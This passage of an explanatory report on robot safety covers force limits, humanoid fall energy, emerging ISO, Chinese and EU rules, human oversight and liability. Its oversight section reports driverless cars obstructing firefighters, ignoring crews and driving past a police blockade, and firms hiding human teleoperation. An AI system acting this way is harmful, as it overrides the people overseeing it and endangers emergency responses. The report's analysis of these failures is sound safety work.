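| Knee | 220 N | 440 N | 220 N (kneecap) |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 220 N (shin) |

For most of the body, the specification allows an impact to be twice as forceful as steady squeezing because it is over quickly. It allows no increase for the head, and designers should prevent contact with the head wherever feasible.

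A robot has to stay within both the force and the pressure limits. Suppose a gripper presses the back of a hand with 130 N, which is within the force limit. If the contact area is 1 cm², the pressure is 130 N per cm², which is also acceptable. If a sharp edge reduces the area to 0.5 cm², the pressure rises to 260 N per cm², which is too high. The designer could fix this by rounding the edge, without changing the motors or software.

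The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt. They are therefore meant to prevent pain as well as injury, which makes them cautious for an adult worker. They may be too high for a child or an old person with thin skin, so they are better suited to factories than to nursing homes.

The limits also allow very little energy in an impact. The specification models the chest as a spring that needs 25 N for each millimetre of compression. At the impact limit of 280 N, the chest has absorbed about 1.6 joules, as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar gains when it falls 16 centimetres. Arms that work within these limits are therefore usually light and slow.

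### Service robots

Robots that work in homes, shops and hotels come under ISO 13482. The first edition dates from 2014, when people had little experience using such robots. Many types are now on the market, each with its own hazards, and BSI, the British standards body, notes that the 2014 text paid too little attention to these differences.

The revised standard applies to service robots for private and professional use, but not to industrial or medical robots. The 2024 draft also excludes toys, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. For most hazards, it covers safe design, safeguards, information for users and verification, in that order. The list of hazards is broader than the one for a factory arm and includes mental stress, mistaken decisions by the robot, and instability while the robot is travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something. The draft also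 has a section on using lifts.

The vote on the draft revision closed in November 2024, and the final text has been registered for approval since July 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026, so manufacturers were working with a 12-year-old edition while selling robots developed after it was written.

Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots in factories. According to a notice from the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

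### Robots that need power to stand

When something goes wrong with a factory arm, the usual remedy is to cut the power, and brakes then lock the joints in place. A cart that loses power rolls to a halt, but a humanoid collapses and may fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

Engineers partly solve this with a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. When someone presses the emergency stop on Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, the motors keep their power until the robot has halted without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

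Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned about the problem from experience. The third generation of its robot Digit relied on a remote stop button. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell if it lost communication with the controller. The next version carried its own safety computer, separate from the main control system, which could step in if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. The robot also made a controlled stop if it lost communication, and customers' staff got a hand-held control for stopping it.

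A simple circuit can stop a factory arm even if all the arm's software has crashed. On a walking robot, the circuit can trigger a stop, but software and motors have to keep the robot balanced until it is standing still or sitting. If the fault is in the balance software or a leg motor, a controlled stop may be impossible. A safe stop therefore depends on some of the most complicated parts of the robot, which are also the hardest to prove reliable.

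### The energy of a fall

In his essay on humanoids and dexterity, Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He once stood much too close to a Digit when it fell, and has not dared to go near a walking one since. A robot 1.75 metres tall can topple onto something almost 1.75 metres away, and can reach farther if it stumbles first or has its arms out. Three metres is a rule of thumb that leaves a sensible margin.

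Many people have stood beside half-size humanoids and felt safe, as Brooks has. He argues that this is misleading because of how size affects weight. If a designer doubles every length of a robot, its volume and mass increase eightfold (2³). Brooks says the energy needed to move it also increases by eight. That is right for the force needed to produce a given acceleration, but it understates the energy of a fall, which is

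*E* = *mgh*,

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. Doubling the robot's size also doubles *h*, so the energy increases by a factor of 16. A robot that is only 50% larger falls with about five times the energy.

The table compares an earlier model of Digit with the G1, a smaller humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. It assumes the centre of mass is halfway up the robot and drops all the way to the floor, which slightly overstates the energy.

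| | Unitree G1 | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.32 m | 1.75 m |
| Mass | 35 kg | 65 kg |
| Drop of the centre of mass | 0.66 m | 0.875 m |
| Energy of a fall | 230 joules | 560 joules |

Digit falls with about 2.5 times the energy of the G1. Scaling alone would predict 3.1 times, because a G1 enlarged to Digit's height would weigh over 80 kg. Brooks expects large robots to need disproportionately thick legs, which would make them even heavier than scaling predicts. Digit is instead lighter, though it and the G1 are different designs from different companies.

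His main point is still right. A fall by Digit releases about 350 times the 1.6 joules that the contact limits allow for the chest. Most of that energy would go into the floor and the robot, but if only 1% of it went into someone's chest, that would be more than three times the limit. Even the G1's 230 joules are far above the limit, so people who feel safe beside a small humanoid may be relying mainly on its not falling. Carrying a 23 kg load at a height of 1 metre adds about 225 joules.

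A falling robot can also hit people with moving limbs. Today's humanoids recover from a stumble by driving their stiff legs with powerful motors. The legs normally push against the ground and lose the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds, but if the recovery fails, they may swing freely through the air. A reader suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot sensed a fall, and using padding and lighter materials. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast, "like an axe falling on you". His reply answers the suggestion about the motors, but padding and a lighter body would still reduce the harm, and designers could also teach a robot to crouch early when it starts to lose its balance.

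### Barriers now, shared space later

Digit's makers mostly agree that people should keep away from a walking robot. When they wrote their account, every Digit they had deployed worked behind physical barriers, in a work cell. In the comments under Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for the company says that this is normal in robotics, so humanoids need no special treatment from regulators in the short term. The commenter also says that a 24-month plan for a robot that can leave its cell in a factory "remains a conservative timeline". Brooks replied that he doubted it.

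Barriers keep people safe, but they remove much of the reason for buying a humanoid. If a robot has to work alone inside a plexiglass box, the box could hold a conventional arm instead. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own walls.

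In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. Sensors and AI software detect people nearby, and the robot stops or sits down if it might hit them. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Sitting is a good response for a machine that can fall because it lowers the centre of mass. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, adds that a partner company is supplying a hand-held stop device and sensing beyond the robot's own. The extra sensing could help at a blind corner, where the robot might otherwise detect someone too late.

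Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so the 24-month plan from late 2025 is roughly on schedule. But Agility is aiming only for what it calls "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. Brooks was writing about robots that would work centimetres from people and help old people out of bed, which Digit 5 is not meant to do.

The safe distance may also be long. If a humanoid takes 1.5 seconds to stop or sit, someone walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time, and the other terms in the formula add to that distance. Buyers should ask Agility for the stopping time, because the longer it is, the more often the robot will have to interrupt its work in a busy aisle.

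Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. This is useful evidence of durability, but earlier versions of its Digit robot had to work behind barriers, so we can learn little from those hours about what happens when people walk past. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar robots on wheels, so wheels seem the better choice wherever the floor is flat.

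### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that can fall. The draft, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the draft includes two-wheeled balancing robots.

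In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, so the committee's members were still commenting on it. It then has to pass a wider vote and get final approval. The revision of ISO 13482 was still unpublished more than a year and a half after its own wider vote, even though it was an update of an existing text. Digit 5 will therefore probably reach customers before the standard that should cover it. Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1 and a related American technical report, so it has the same conflict of interest as the robot makers drafting China's ethics standard.

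The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover humanoids in shops, hospital wards or homes, where many people hope to use them. Some of those uses come under ISO 13482, which was not written mainly for walking machines. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid steered remotely, even though it would fall just as hard as an autonomous one. A second part, on installing these robots at a particular site, will follow.

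Agility observes that humanoids blur the old division between industrial and service robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes an ISO working draft of requirements common to both, but the draft excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers. A company that moves a humanoid from its warehouse to its shop floor would still have to assess it under a different standard.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use of humanoids, along with high costs and the lack of a strong business case (statement carried by LiveNews.co.nz).

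### China's six humanoid standards

China approved six national standards for humanoids before ISO finished its own. Five set technical requirements, covering general terms and structure, perception of the surroundings, decisions and planning, movement control, and object handling. The sixth covers simulated testing. All six take effect on 1 April 2027 and are voluntary, unlike the nine mandatory standards that China's industry ministry has proposed.

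The set mainly covers performance, including success rates for grasping. Its clearest safety figure is an advised maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which the *Beijing Daily* describes as about half an adult's strolling pace. Halving the speed from 1 m/s cuts the energy of a robot's forward motion to a quarter, from about 33 joules to 8 for a 65 kg robot.

Even at 0.5 m/s, a robot may hit a person too hard. In the ISO/TS 15066 model, a rigid 65 kg robot that walks into someone's chest at that speed produces a force of about 390 N, above the limit of 280 N. It would have to slow to about 0.36 m/s to meet the limit. Padding would reduce the force, and so would a body that yields on contact. The speed limit also doesn't reduce the energy of a fall, which is 560 joules whether the robot was walking or standing still, although a slower robot may fall less often.

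The control-rate requirements are more relevant to balance. A humanoid has to update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second and calculate its whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds. Its joint controllers should complete each cycle within a millisecond. E Lei says that below 200 updates a second a humanoid can barely move, or moves awkwardly. These requirements exclude machines that could not balance properly, but a robot that meets them all could still fall on a wet floor.

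E Lei also compares the standards to universal screw holes in cars, because common interfaces would let a parts maker supply many robot companies. This could improve safety indirectly, because a sensor or brake used in many robots will build up a longer track record than one made for a single model.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, before most of these standards are ready.

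A machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements only if its manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has cited in its *Official Journal*. This route is largely unavailable for humanoids. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide in *Robot Magazine*, lists five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide was written. Manufacturers can still sell humanoids, but they will have to demonstrate safety with their own risk assessments and tests, which give buyers less to compare.

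The guide advises buyers to decide, before they talk to a supplier, where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet, because the rules depend on the robot's use, not its shape. A claim that a humanoid is "compliant" is incomplete unless the seller specifies the use.

### Trust and learned behaviour

Safety standards set no limit for trust comparable to the 140 N force limit for the chest. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, though some showed that users' trust also affects safety. The draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on people's awareness of robots, but a person who notices a quiet robot behind them may still not know whether it will stop.

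Risk assessment could treat overtrust as foreseeable misuse. The scope of ISO 25785-1 includes specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. In the evacuation experiments, people relied on a robot that had recently failed, so manufacturers should be able to foresee such reliance. A standard could require them to test how close people come to a robot after working beside it for a week, and to design for that distance instead of the one in the manual.

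Such a test would be especially useful for robots without barriers. A fence protects workers equally well whatever they believe about the robot behind it. Without a fence, staff who see a humanoid stop correctly every day will learn that they can walk close to it, and they may keep doing so when dust on a camera has made the robot slower to detect them.

The standard procedure is harder to apply to learned behaviour, because engineers cannot list every hazard of a robot that may choose actions nobody planned. A robot could stay within every speed and force limit and still put a soft toy on a hot stove. The tests of semantic safety are meant to cover such cases, but a good average score is much weaker evidence of safety than a circuit that physically limits a motor.

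AI is also becoming part of the safety equipment. An Agility representative explains in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that a humanoid coming down an aisle must recognise that someone is a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. Asimov's First Law also requires a robot to recognise humans, which the hospital cart didn't need to do because it had a bumper. If the software does not recognise a person who is crouching or carrying a large box, the robot may not stop.

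Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on using AI in safety functions. The company wants developers to measure how often a model fails and why, and to keep monitoring it after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. Both are necessary, but monitoring finds some failures only after they have happened. A simple distance sensor that stops the robot for any obstacle would be a useful backup, although it would also stop the robot for some pillars.

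The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess any system that uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function before the machine is sold. The wording is unclear about whether this includes a model that learned to detect people during development but no longer changes in use. The requirement does not cover learned behaviour outside the safety functions, such as how the robot decides what to pick up.

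In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI training data, argues that avoiding collisions is the wrong place to start, because if a robot has to rely on it, something earlier in its decisions has already gone wrong. Cass wants companies to show how they learn from every failure, and thinks humanoid makers are about ten years behind driverless car companies in collecting the necessary data. iMerit would profit from collecting that data, but the gap he describes is plausible, since humanoids have spent most of their working hours in places arranged to prevent surprises.

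## Human oversight and the freedom of people nearby to act

A robot can obey every limit on speed and force and still stop a nurse from doing her job. Brooks's second law addresses such obstruction by requiring that robots not take away people's agency, especially when the robots are failing.

Brooks gives the example of hospital robots that carry dirty sheets and dishes away from the wards, which are meant to make nurses' work easier. But a robot that does not notice an emergency may block a trolley taking a critically ill patient to treatment. A force limit would not help, because the robot has touched nobody. The robot may also be obeying its instructions exactly, and the nurses it blocks may have had no part in giving them.

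The law sets no threshold for obstruction. Anything in a corridor gets in someone's way, even a laundry trolley, but a nurse can push the trolley aside or shout for the porter who left it. The law therefore seems to be more about whether people can do anything when a robot obstructs them than about how often it does so. Brooks's account of driverless cars supports this reading. When one got stuck at a junction in San Francisco, drivers, pedestrians and the police all had to wait until a remote operator paid attention to it.

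### Driverless cars and San Francisco's firefighters

By 8 August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). The cars identified in the reports belonged to Waymo and Cruise. The table shows some of the incidents.

| Date in 2023 | What the car did | What people could do about it |
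|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Kept advancing towards firefighters and their hoses | A firefighter shouted, banged on the bonnet and finally smashed a window, which stopped it |
| 9 May | Stopped behind a fire truck that was reversing into its station | Neither the firefighter nor the company's attendant could move it, and the car's window closed while they were talking; the truck drove round the block |
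| 7 June | Blocked a fire engine inside its station | A remote employee needed more than 8 minutes to get the car into manual mode |
| 14 July | Occupied the space a truck needed for its ladder at a burning block of flats | The crew waited 30 seconds, and the car did not move |
| 26 July | Stopped right beside a fire engine at a fire | It stayed for about 30 minutes |

Brooks writes that firefighters could not communicate with the cars. According to the reports, firefighters sometimes reached an employee through the car's intercom, but the employee could not help quickly or at all. Brooks points out that a firefighter can wave or shout at a human driver and rely on the respect that most people have for the emergency services.

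The failures also tended to come at the worst times. On 21 March, when a windstorm felled a record number of trees, the department wrote four reports, more than on any other day. During the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked crews responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

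None of these figures is a rate, and the reports do not compare autonomous vehicles with human drivers, who also block fire engines. It is unclear whether things have improved since 2023. In July 2026 a fire department spokesman told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal reports, but did not say what period they covered (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). He said engines still sometimes ended up nose to nose with a Waymo car that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is reasonable in most places, but in a narrow street it blocks the engine.

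### The rules since then

California passed a law on the problem in 2024, and the state's DMV adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. They give the emergency services several new powers:

- Since 1 July 2026, each company has had to run a dedicated telephone line and answer it within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must be aware of the car's situation. A voice link at the car must work equally fast.
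- Local officials can close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).
- Companies must explain to the emergency services how to immobilise a car and how to move it, either with remote staff or without them.
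- Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

The notices carry no set penalty, and according to the California State Assembly paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. The DMV does have new sanctions, such as limiting a company's fleet or hours. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did.

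A quick answer from the company also doesn't guarantee that the car will move quickly. In the incident of 7 June 2023, the crew had already reached an employee, and the car still took more than eight minutes to move. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), Damon Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, complained that companies did not have to send anyone to the scene, so emergency crews could end up dealing with the car themselves. He was arguing for a further bill, SB 1246, which has since become law. From 2028 it requires stronger support from operators and allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 30-minute threshold would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay but almost none of the incidents in the table, although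 a crew trying to place a ladder cannot wait even five minutes.

Other authorities are acting too. Texas now requires driverless fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A bill in Congress would set national standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). In July, NHTSA (2026), the federal vehicle safety regulator, told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It called a car's inability to respond properly a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It has also started developing performance standards for driverless cars, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

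The federal letter addresses the right part of the problem, because telephone lines and closed areas help only after someone has had time to call or send a message, whereas a car that recognises hoses and flares needs no call or message. Cars still fail at this kind of recognition. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a November 2026 video from San Francisco in which a Waymo car tries to get round police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

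### Supervisors, remote operators and bystanders

"Human oversight" can mean oversight by people with very different powers. A supervisor is in charge of the robot and answers for its work. A remote operator helps it from a distance, usually with one problem at a time. A bystander happens to be nearby and has no authority over the robot.

| | Supervisor | Remote operator | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
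| Example | Nurse in charge of a ward's cart | Employee who answers a car's request for help | Visitor in the corridor, firefighter in the street |
| What they can see | The robot's status, and its surroundings if they are present | Camera pictures, slightly out of date | The whole scene, but not what the robot will do next |
| What they can decide | Whether the robot should be working at all | How it should get past this obstacle | Nothing about the robot |
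| What they can do | Stop it, redirect it or withdraw it from service | Advise it or, in some systems, drive it | Shout, step aside, or press a button if there is one |
| How soon | Within seconds if they are watching | Seconds to minutes, depending on the queue | At once, if they have any means to act |

The firefighter is the most awkward case because he has legal authority over the whole street but no more control over the car than a bystander. In most of the 2023 incidents, the person with the best view and the most urgent need to control the car was the least able to do so.

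A simple design feature can give bystanders some control over a robot. In his essay on AI, Brooks argues that most successful AI systems have a person in the loop who makes up for their mistakes, and he mentions the handle on a Roomba. When the robot gets stuck, its owner picks it up and moves it. A visitor could do the same without training or a password. This works because a Roomba is light, so makers of cars and full-size humanoids need another solution.

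California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car information, advice or a new goal while its own software does the driving. Both must be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from emergency crews.

Most companies rely on assistants who advise cars without driving them. In early 2026 the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla said its staff could also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But an assistant's advice can still cause a serious mistake. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

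All seven companies refused to say how often their staff help. California's new reporting rules will cover only some of these cases. Companies must report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to fetch it or drive it away, but they do not have to report a stop if an assistant's advice gets the car moving again.

SFCTA notes that Waymo also declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car. The ratio matters most when many cars need help at once. If each of the 1,593 stops during the power cut had needed two minutes of an operator's attention, that would have been 53 hours of work, enough to keep 20 operators busy for more than two and a half hours. A ratio that is more than enough on an ordinary evening can be far too low during a disaster, when firefighters are also most likely to be calling.

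### How far a car travels during a delay

A remote operator always sees the car's surroundings after a slight delay. The average one-way delay between car and operator ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave Markey's office a figure. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American remote assistants and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of the total.

Suppose a remote driver has to stop a car that is travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) when someone steps into the road. The picture takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the driver takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.25 seconds to get back. The total delay *t* is 1.5 seconds, and at speed *v* the car travels

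*d* = *vt* = 13.4 × 1.5 = 20 metres

before it even begins to brake. Hard braking adds roughly another 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour the car would cover under 7 metres during the delay and stop about 1.5 metres later, so a low speed limit for remote driving is sensible.

In his report, the senator treats Waymo's overseas staff as a safety risk partly because of their longer delay. In the example above, using the American staff would save less than 3 of the 20 metres, because most of the delay is the driver's own reaction time. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an assistant is advising a stationary car. The senator's other concern, that half the staff hold no American driving licence, seems more relevant to a mistake about a school bus, though nobody has established that it caused one.

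The new rules allow 30 seconds for answering the telephone, and a car at this speed would travel 400 metres in that time. The telephone line can therefore help with a car that is stuck, but not with one that is rolling towards a hose. In that case, the car has to avoid the hose itself, or someone beside it needs a way to stop it.

### Why supervisors lose track

A supervisor who is watching closely might do better than a remote operator, but it is hard to keep watching closely when little happens. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported tests in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. The supervisor of a robot that fails once in 20 days has far fewer events to notice than the people in Mackworth's tests did.

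Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, described a related problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the person with the rare and difficult cases. But doing the routine work kept the person in practice and aware of what was going on. When the machine can't handle a situation, the supervisor has little time to work out what it was doing, what has gone wrong and what to do next.

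Most measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine come from driving simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds after only watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. At that speed, a car covers almost 190 metres in six seconds.

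People take over faster when the situation is urgent. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers took a little under three seconds on average. But people who take over quickly may do it badly. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, those with less warning decided sooner and generally reacted worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. A company that measures only how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel will therefore overestimate how safe its handovers are.

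These numbers don't transfer directly to other robots. A hospital cart moving at 1 metre per second covers only six metres in six seconds, and a nurse can usually see at a glance what it is doing. Taking over safely from a humanoid halfway through lifting a patient would be much harder, because the nurse would first have to understand the grip and balance of both the robot and the patient.

### More autonomy needs more coordination

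Murphy and Woods argue that a more autonomous robot must also work better with people. For example, a hospital cart that follows a fixed route needs little more than a way to stop, but one that chooses its own route has to show people where it is going, recognise who may redirect it, and detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can do. If it then hands over control, it also has to give the person enough information about the situation to continue.

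They want designers to identify in advance the kinds of situation that call for a transfer of control. Some of these are predictable, so a person can take over before a difficult stretch instead of in the middle of it. The robot models that Cui and colleagues tested were poor at judging when to hand over control.

Keeping a human in full control is not a safe alternative. Murphy and Woods point out that remote operators work through a screen with a time delay, and are often tired or overloaded. A robot with no reflexes of its own has to wait for the operator's command before it can avoid even an immediate danger. This is one reason they would sometimes not let a person override the robot.

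In the school bus incident, the car should have rejected the assistant's advice, but at the fire scenes it should have given way to the firefighters. A general rule that ranked humans above machines, or machines above humans, would get one of these cases wrong. It would be better to ask whether the person or the car has better information about the particular decision. A firefighter knows where the hoses will go, while the car may have detected a cyclist behind it. The firefighter could therefore tell the car to back out of the street, and the car could wait until the way was clear. California's 2024 law allows this, because it lets an emergency official either move a car or cause it to move as directed.

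Controls that anyone can use will also attract misuse. In 2023, activists discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a driverless car. On 28 July, firefighters used a cone as an improvised stop button when a Cruise car came dangerously close to their truck. The company's representative asked them to remove the cone so that staff could move the car remotely. A firefighter trusted the cone more than the remote operator and refused to remove it until somebody arrived in person.

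One compromise is to let anybody stop a robot but allow only authorised people to make it move. A visitor could then halt the medicine cart but not send it to another floor. However, stopping a robot can also cause problems. A car that a prankster stops on a railway crossing is more dangerous than a moving one, and a cart that stops in a lift doorway blocks the lift for everyone. A public stop control might therefore have to let the robot travel a few more metres to get out of the way.

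### Is a pressed stop button a failure?

Brooks accepts that most robots need a stop button, but counts a customer's wish to press it as a failure by the robot's makers.

This is a sound goal for designers. A manufacturer that relies on customers to stop its robot shifts its own responsibility to people who may not be watching. European machinery law similarly treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. But the law still generally requires a stop button, except on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Designers cannot foresee every fault, and the button works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The firefighter who broke a car's window in January 2023 needed such a button but had none.

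Brooks's view becomes risky if managers use it to blame the people who press the button. If a warehouse counted every press against the shift responsible, staff would hesitate, and even one second matters when a robot arm is moving towards someone. The robot is also not at fault for every press. A nurse might stop a cart to keep the corridor clear because a patient has collapsed in the next doorway. A company could record every press and investigate it as a possible design fault, while telling staff that nobody will blame them for an unnecessary one.

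Better robots also make the emergency stop button harder to use, because staff rarely need it. If a ward needs it once in two years, most nurses will never have pressed it, and a temporary nurse may not know where it is. Hospitals deal with the same problem for fire extinguishers through drills and standard colours. Emergency stops already have a standard look, usually a red button on a yellow background. On a walking robot, the button also has to trigger a controlled stop instead of just cutting the power.

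### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
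- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 places a matching duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rules out a supervisor who needs a manager's permission to switch off a failing robot.

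The clause about automation bias is unusual because it addresses overtrust in a statute. But it requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of the bias, and some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed a broken robot despite a warning. A provider could comply more usefully by giving supervisors practice with staged failures.

Article 14 covers only robots with high-risk AI. Under the Act as passed in 2024, AI in a machine is high-risk if it works as a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment before sale. A learned system that detects people and stops a humanoid could qualify, but a learned route planner in a cart with an ordinary bumper probably would not. For AI in products such as machinery, these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. On either date, Article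 14 does not yet bind the makers of such robots.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply sooner, from 20 January 2027, and is more specific about remote supervision. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movement and surroundings, and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run unless the function is active. These requirements address the loss of awareness better than a general duty of oversight, because an inspector can check what appears on the supervisor's screen. However, the regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, and one person can't follow 40 robots at once, even with an accurate view of them.

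Both laws are mainly about the person in charge, and neither gives the visitor in the corridor a general right to move a robot out of the way. California's rules for driverless cars come closer to Brooks's second law, but they protect the emergency services, not a pedestrian or driver stuck behind the car.

### Remote operators in the home

Home robots may need remote help more than cars do, because homes vary more than roads. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid Neo in October 2025, it said an employee could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried the robot at the time saw a person control every task remotely.

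Under this arrangement, the customer gets clean dishes, the company gets training data, and an operator might notice that an elderly owner has fallen. But it also lets a stranger see and handle things inside the home. The operator of a kitchen robot may see medicines, letters and children, whereas a remote assistant for a car sees a public street. Owners may also not realise how many people can see what a robot records. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures from test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media through contractors who labelled images. The testers had agreed to the recording, but probably did not expect the pictures to be shared in this way.

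1X said that owners would decide when an operator could connect, and that they could also blur people in the picture and put rooms off limits. These controls are sensible for the owner, but a guest or a visiting nurse has not agreed to being watched and may not know it is happening. A light that comes on whenever an operator is connected would alert them, provided that software could not turn it off and that people knew what it meant. China's new ethics guidelines include privacy among their basic principles, but the marker they require shows only that the machine is a robot, not whether a person is operating it.

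Hiding human help also raises a question of honesty, and Brooks accuses some companies of deliberately concealing the people who help run their robots. He claims that firms supplying delivery robots to university campuses sell the appearance of being at the forefront of technology and do not really provide a robot service. He offers no figures for this, and a campus that gets its parcels delivered might not mind. A household has more reason to care, because someone who buys an autonomous robot and receives a remotely operated one has in effect hired a cleaner they have never met, who may work in another country and whose employer can end the service.

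Sellers could state, for each chore, how many minutes of human control the robot needs per hour of work. A buyer could then see, for example, that the robot vacuums on its own but needs a person to control it when it loads the dishwasher, and could decide which of the two chores to allow when guests are in the house.

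## Liability when a robot causes harm

Liability law decides who has to compensate someone a robot injures. This is hardest to decide when the owner has trusted the robot with a job its manual forbids.

Suppose a household robot's manual limits it to loads of 2 kg and warns against letting it carry hot food near people. Its owner has let it carry pans to the table anyway, about twice a day for three months, and it has never dropped one. One evening she asks it to bring a 3 kg pan of soup to a table where a friend is sitting. The robot requests help, a remote operator takes over, and the gripper slips. The pan burns the friend's arm and breaks her wrist. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €60,000.

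She could sue any of four parties, or several at once.

| Defendant | What the visitor would have to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the robot | The robot was defective and the defect caused her injury, or the maker was careless | The owner ignored the manual |
| Supplier of the gripping software | The software was defective and made the robot defective | The maker's design or instructions caused the problem |
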